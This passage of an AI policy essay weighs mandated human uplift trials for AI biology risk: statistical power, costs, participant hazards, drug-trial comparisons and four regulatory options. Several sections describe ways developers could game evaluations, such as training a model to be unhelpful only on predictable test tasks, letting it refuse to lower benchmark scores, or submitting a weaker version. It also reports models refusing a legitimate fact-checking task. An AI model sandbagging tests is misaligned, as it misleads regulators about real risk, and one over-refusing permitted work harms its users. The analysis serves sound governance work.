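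Other calls for stricter oversight are less specific about human trials. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that the United States should vet the most powerful models before release, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear energy, but this argument doesn't establish which tests to use. MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and work with outsiders on new ones, which Anthropic could do without a law.

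### Results would often arrive too late

Developers release new models much faster than anyone can run a large laboratory trial. A law requiring a trial for each model would either delay releases by months or produce results about models that companies had already replaced.

Some human trials are faster. Participants in Amazon's trial spent at most two days writing plans, but a planning trial does not include the laboratory work.

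METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), which draws on the experience of running Active Site's trial, accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible. It suggests a large trial every six months instead. This would avoid the delays of running a trial for every release, but the trial could come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

A legal deadline would create another problem, because a developer could release a model before testing was finished. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal testing would allow this if the government evaluator missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, points out that the testing requirement would therefore be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. Human trials would make this worse because they take much longer than automated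 tests. Without a deadline, though, an understaffed agency could hold back a harmless model indefinitely.

### A weak trial could give false reassurance

A rule that only required companies to run a trial would reward them for running small ones. Suppose a model triples novices' success rate, from 6.6% to 19.8%. A company that tests 25 people with the model and 25 without it has about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. The other 60% of the time, it could truthfully announce that it had found no significant uplift.

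Regulators could reverse this incentive by making the company show that uplift is below a set limit. If two of the 25 people in each group succeeded, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about −15 to +15 percentage points. If the limit were 10 points, the company could not rule out an uplift that large, so it would need a larger trial to pass.

The law or the regulator would have to set that limit first. Otherwise, a mandate would produce more data without making decisions any clearer.

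Even a large trial covers only certain people, tasks and models. METR suggests treating trials as "first among equals" among kinds of evidence. Paskov and colleagues similarly want policy decisions to rest on several studies with complementary designs. They warn that weak or poorly described studies could cause unnecessary restrictions as well as false confidence. Both support human evidence, but neither supports using a single trial to decide whether a company may release a model.

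### Small developers could not pay

The largest AI companies can afford a $1.9 million trial, but most start-ups and university groups cannot. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to the most capable models, as the EU does with its rules on systemic risk.

An exemption based on company size would be riskier, because a small company can download a powerful model, train it further on biology and release the result. It would make more sense to base the rule on what the model can do and subsidise the trial if the developer cannot afford it.

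Money would not immediately fix the shortage of people who can run good trials. For *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics. There was broad agreement that human research is valuable, but respondents often lacked time, funding or access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value human research less than others did and to collaborate less across disciplines. (Most of the recruitment was through one conference, so the results may not represent staff at AI companies.)

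If a law suddenly required dozens of trials, companies would probably compete for the few experienced teams and give the remaining trials to people who had never run one. Phasing in the requirement would reduce the risk of the "human-washing" that the survey warns about.

### Trials could teach people dangerous skills

Laboratory trials carry less of this risk than one might expect, because participants mostly learn techniques that universities already teach. Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety first in choosing a task. They argue that a task should use no hazardous materials and that no likely mistake should produce any.

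Written exercises are more worrying. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant an imaginary attacker's life history, motives and path to radicalisation, then asked for a plan from that person's point of view, so hundreds of people practised thinking like an attacker. One such study may be worth the risk, but a law that led every company to run its own would multiply the number of people who get this practice. Regulators should therefore prefer harmless laboratory tasks wherever researchers can use them to answer the same question.

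A law that required private companies to experiment on people should also require independent ethics approval to protect participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without federal funding may not legally require a formal ethics review, although they recommend one.

### Experts may become dangerous before novices do

Trained people may be able to misuse a model long before novices can, because they know what to ask, notice more of the model's mistakes and can already do laboratory work. If a law required safeguards only after novices succeeded in a trial, companies could keep releasing stronger models without those safeguards even after trained people could misuse them.

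Some past attackers were trained scientists, not beginners. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. A biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

A group can gain the most skill from a model without being the first to become dangerous. Suppose an attack requires a skill level of 80. If a model's help raises a novice from 10 to 50 and an expert from 70 to 85, the novice gains much more, but only the expert can now carry out the attack. The larger estimated gains for novices in RAND's hacking trial are therefore consistent with experts becoming dangerous first.

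There is little direct evidence of how much AI models help experts in biology. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Mythos Preview worked on one target protein at a time with minimal human help, and 35.1% of its designs succeeded. Anthropic predicts that expert protein designers would get even better results by guiding the model. Its concern that an unprotected Claude Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers was also a judgement, not a measurement of uplift.

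One good reason to keep testing novices is that there are so many of them. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 100,000 have advanced training in biology. If one adult in a million would attempt an attack, that makes about 100 people without the training and 0.1 with it. For the two groups to pose the same total risk, a trained attacker would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one. That could be true today, but a model that helped novices even slightly could change it. The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause harm.

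A sensible mandate would therefore cover both groups. Experts differ so much in experience that two small groups of them could be badly mismatched. Researchers could instead give each expert two similar tasks in random order, one with the model and one without, and compare each expert's results. Recruiting experts and defining success would still be difficult.

### How far does the comparison with drug trials go?

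Preregistration, random assignment and blinded grading carry over well from drug trials, and Active Site used all three. A mandate could also require graders who are independent of the developer.

Medicine also has standard checklists for planning and reporting trials. Those for medical AI cover details such as the model's version and how its maker will handle updates. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that these checklists still assume a treatment that stays the same, a clinical outcome and an established regulator.

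Inspections would be useful too. US regulators visit sites as part of approving drugs and aircraft, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), an analysis of how governments could approve AI models. An inspector at an uplift trial could check that the control group had no AI and that the other group had the right model.

Drug makers and AI developers have different incentives, however. To show that a drug works, its maker has to find an effect, so a small or careless trial usually hurts the company's case. An AI developer hopes to find no effect, and recruiting too few people, training them badly or letting the control group cheat all make that result more likely. (Drug companies face a similar temptation when they look for side effects.) It would therefore be a mistake for regulators to copy the procedures of drug trials without changing what the company has to prove.

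AI models also change faster than drugs. *Certified Safe* notes that a drug's clinical trials can take up to a decade in total. That wait can be worthwhile because patients may use the drug for decades, but AI developers can replace a model within months or change it during a trial.

Drug researchers can also test the outcome they care about on the kind of people who will take the drug. Uplift researchers cannot run an equivalent test, even with more funding or better statistics, because they cannot recruit real attackers or let anyone build a weapon.

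Rare harms are hard to detect in trials of both drugs and AI models. If none of 150 people using a model succeeds at a harmful task, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Drug regulators deal with rare side effects partly by collecting reports after a drug goes on sale, but the first clear report of harm from an AI model could be of an attack.

Aircraft testing may be a better comparison for some AI risks. *Certified Safe* describes thousands of hours of test flights, which examine the product itself and need no control group. Testing whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack alone is similar.

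### Four options between a full mandate and no rule

Existing proposals leave out many practical details, so most of the arrangements in this table are inferences.

| Option | Who pays | Who runs it | Effect on release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial when a company claims low risk despite high scores | The developer, with help for small ones | An independent evaluator, on tasks from a public institute | Months of delay, unless the developer adds safeguards instead |
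| Standing public trials | Taxpayers or a levy on large developers | A public institute or a nonprofit contractor | No direct delay |
| A duty to report trials | The developer, plus a public budget for the registry | Developers run the trials; an institute keeps the registry | Almost none |
| Safeguards by default | Developers and the legitimate users they restrict | Developers, with outside checks | Little delay if the safeguards are ready |

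### Requiring a trial to support a low-risk claim

Under this rule, the developer of a model that exceeded a set benchmark score could either treat the model as dangerous and protect it accordingly, or run a human trial to show that people gain little from it.

The rule would apply to Reflection AI's Beam, a downloadable model. Beam outscored experts, but the company judged that it gives novices no material uplift. Its 20-person trial would be too small to satisfy the rule.

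If 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI and the model made no difference, a trial would need about 76 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that uplift was below 10 percentage points. Active Site's trial was about that size. If 30% succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 260 people per group.

Most companies that keep their models on their own servers would probably choose safeguards, because adding them is faster than running a trial. The rule would therefore mainly affect developers of downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove. It would seriously burden open release, but a delay is easier to justify when the company cannot withdraw the model after release.

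A developer could game the rule by choosing a task so easy that almost everyone finishes it, or so hard that nobody in either group does. If nobody finishes, measured uplift would be zero however much the model helped. A public institute should therefore choose the tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a task into independent parts, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. This would make it harder to conceal a large benefit by including an impossible early step.

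Companies could also lower their benchmark scores by letting the model refuse questions. To prevent this, an outside evaluator should run the benchmark on a version that rarely refuses.

Vaccaro and colleagues support a similar requirement, but they do not tie it to a company's claim of low risk. That link is an inference from the cases where companies have most needed human evidence.

### Publicly funded standing trials

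Public institutes could run trials on a fixed schedule and test several companies' models together. METR suggests that companies pool money for regular trials or that AI safety institutes run them. It says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants.

The cost would be manageable. At Active Site's cost per participant, two 500-person trials a year would total at most about $12.4 million, or about $830,000 per developer if 15 large developers split it equally.

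Paskov and colleagues found support among practitioners for a shared library of tasks that several organisations could contribute to. One interviewee also suggested studying staged releases, in which some customers get a model before others and researchers can cheaply compare the two groups. This might work well for measuring productivity, but it would reveal little about weapons risks, because researchers cannot watch ordinary customers attempt a dangerous task.

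Standing trials would not delay releases, so a dangerous model could be in use for months before anyone tested it. A company could also release its strongest model just after a round of trials began, or give the institute a version that was less helpful than the one it sold. If the tasks were predictable, it could train the model to be unhelpful only on those tasks. Regulators could reduce these problems by requiring access to a fixed version without safeguards and by changing some of the tasks each time.

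### A duty to report trials

Companies can currently run several trials and publish only the most reassuring one. Suppose a model does help people, and each of three small, independent trials has a 40% chance of detecting the effect. The chance that at least one finds no significant effect is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A register of the trials companies start would expose this selection.

Vaccaro and colleagues want independent reviewers to check the methods of preregistered studies before data collection begins. McCaslin and colleagues recommend stating who counted as a novice and what size of effect a study could detect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which includes uplift studies, shows that the industry is also interested in common reporting practices. None of these positions supports a legal duty to report every trial.

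*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, which proposes a broader registry, warns that poor studies could make the entries useless, that checking them might waste experts' time, and that the registry could draw attention to hazardous research. Keeping sensitive entries confidential would address only the last problem.

Companies might call their trials "pilots" to avoid registering them, so the law should cover any study that compares people with and without a model. Companies might also stop running trials altogether. To discourage that, the law could require every large developer to state whether it has run a trial and, if not, why not.

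Legal protection could also help. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes shielding developers from some liability if they submit models for testing and address the risks that testers find. The proposal is meant for independent evaluations, but the same protection could cover human trials.

A duty to report is probably the easiest option to justify because it costs little, delays nothing and makes every other kind of human evidence more trustworthy. However, it would not create new evidence.

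### Safeguards by default

Governments could require strong safeguards on any model with advanced biological abilities, without first determining whether it provides uplift. SecureBio wants to keep those abilities from unverified users by default. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* would require biosafety certification, or similar assurances, from users of high-risk models. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that recommends several layers of protection. The report's lead author also favours tiered access to the biological data that attackers could most easily misuse.

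This approach avoids the delay of a trial, but it also hinders legitimate users. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes trying to use AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, so Turner checked the paper by hand. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, many biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of these questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic later relaxed those restrictions.

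Someone still has to decide which abilities are advanced and which safeguards are good enough. The US government has already had to decide this in a hurry. According to SecureBio, officials worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the government later lifted the restrictions.

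A developer could satisfy a vague rule with filters that look strict but are easy to bypass. Regulators would therefore need to have people test the filters, including skilled people trying to defeat them. These tests can be much shorter than an eight-week laboratory trial, and evaluators can repeat them when a developer changes its filters.

Requiring safeguards by default would be reasonable for models that companies keep on their own servers. Filters and identity checks offer little protection once someone has downloaded a model, so for downloadable models regulators would have to choose between restricting the release and asking the developer for convincing evidence that people could do little harm with the model.
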